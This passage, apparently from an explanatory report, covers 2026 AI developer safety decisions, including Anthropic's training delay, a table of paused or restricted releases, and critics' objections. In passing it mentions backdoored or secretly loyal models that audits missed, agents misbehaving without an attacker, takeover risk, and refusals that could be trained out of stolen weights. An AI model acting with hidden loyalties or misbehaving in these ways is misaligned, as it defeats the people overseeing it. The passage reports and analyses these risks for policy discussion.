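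Anthropic is also slowing the use of AI to build AI. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes an experimental 14-day wait after the company finishes training any model that advances the frontier, during which the model may not help improve the abilities of future models. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which would give people longer to study a model before it can influence its successors. They might find a hidden flaw or backdoor in that time, although the failed audits of secretly loyal models suggest that waiting alone won't reveal one.

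It is unclear how far the written policy led to any of this. One of the policy's tests for automated research is whether AI has helped to double the rate of progress. After examining Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated in November that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI. The policy's test is stricter because it also requires comparison with the fastest progress over at least three generations of models. According to Techkoll's Swedish report *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times wrote that month that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. But Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary step towards a higher standard.

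### Restriction was the usual choice

In most of these decisions, something valuable continued:

| Decision in 2026 | What stopped | What continued | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview (April) | General access | Defensive work by selected partners | Fable 5, with filters, for everyone |
| US government forces a withdrawal (June) | All customers' use of two Anthropic models | Use of Anthropic's other models | Both models returned after 19 days |
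| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 (June) | Wide access at first | Use by a smaller group | Wider release |
| Anthropic pauses risky tests and training (August) | Cybersecurity tests and some training | Other development | Most work resumed with more monitoring |
| OpenAI pauses training (August) | Two weeks of reinforcement learning; the largest run for longer | Smaller runs | New rules for stopping a run |
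| OpenAI halts GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The rollout | Use of earlier models | A further delay for customers |
| Anthropic cuts off its evaluations (October) | Live internet access | Evaluations without it | Less realistic tests, unless it finds a substitute |
| Anthropic delays its next model (November) | Pretraining until at least January | Smaller research projects and existing products | A decision due in January |

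Only the June order clearly took away models that customers were already using, and it lasted less than three weeks. All the other decisions restricted an agent's use or delayed the next step. Companies tend to announce when they hold back, but not that a model was released on schedule, so we can't use the table to estimate how often developers choose caution.

The companies were most open about what their agents could do. They said less about how likely a takeover was, and mostly described risks and benefits in words rather than numbers. They rarely cited ease of reprogramming as a reason for their decisions, even though Anthropic's policy mentions altered weights and anyone who stole Mythos 5 could probably train away its refusals. Most of the decisions concerned customers who might misuse an agent, or agents that misbehaved without an attacker. The main exception was the training delay,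 which was largely about theft.

The benefits were even vaguer. Anthropic could presumably estimate the revenue it lost by holding back Mythos, and its partners could count the flaws they repaired because of it. Without both figures, outsiders can't begin to judge whether the restriction was too tight or too loose, and have to rely on Anthropic's word that it struck the right balance.

### Too lax, too strict or too opaque

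The harshest critics think the developers should stop building their most dangerous systems. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, spoke outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut and said the company should refuse to let AI build its own successors. In The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he argues that only political action will slow the companies down. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* (2026) accuses the companies of giving "lip service" to a slowdown while they continue to train and deploy new models.

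This criticism has some support. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before announcing that it had paused general releases of new advanced models. But "lip service" is too strong a term for the later measures if Anthropic carries them out, because giving up six weeks of a short lead is a real sacrifice.

Some people doubt that Anthropic really gave up six weeks. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asks whether the company might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to their later training, as it would have done anyway. Another replies that Anthropic is also giving something up by moving a significant number of researchers to safety work. A third expects that an employee would expose a fake pause. These are fair points, but an outsider would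 need the original schedule to know how long the delay really is.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the standard itself and calls Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate". He sees no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build such AI safely, or of how the company would recognise that it couldn't. He supports making risk reports compulsory but worries that a developer could satisfy the letter of such a law while hiding the dangers. Anthropic already has one framework for California's AI safety law and a separate scaling policy of its own.

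Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, criticises the laws that Amodei wants. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he objects that the regulator would be a single point of failure, able to switch off AI with nobody to keep it in check. He also expects rules for leading developers to favour the established ones, because they can afford many lawyers and would help write the rules.

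The first part of this objection is hard to dismiss after the June withdrawal, because officials cut off two products and later withheld information about their testing arrangements. But removing the regulator would leave the same decisions to a few executives, who also have no outside check unless they accept one. Published criteria and a right of appeal would be better than removing the regulator. Anthropic's policy suggests sparing smaller developers unnecessary work, which would reduce the problem in the second part of the objection but not the influence of the largest companies.

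Financial pressure will also test the executives' judgement. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, points out that the company's filing for its stock market debut shows who can pause a release, and advises investors to ask whether those people would keep that authority if the company missed a revenue target. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, so shareholders did not immediately react against it. But many things affect a share price on any one day, and the delay had not yet caused the company to miss a target.

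Independent evaluators inside the companies could settle some of these disputes, because they could see the original training schedule, the state of the security work and the reasons for a release. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators employee-like access. thezvi welcomes the promise but reports that neither company has fully kept it, partly because each wants to protect its trade secrets.
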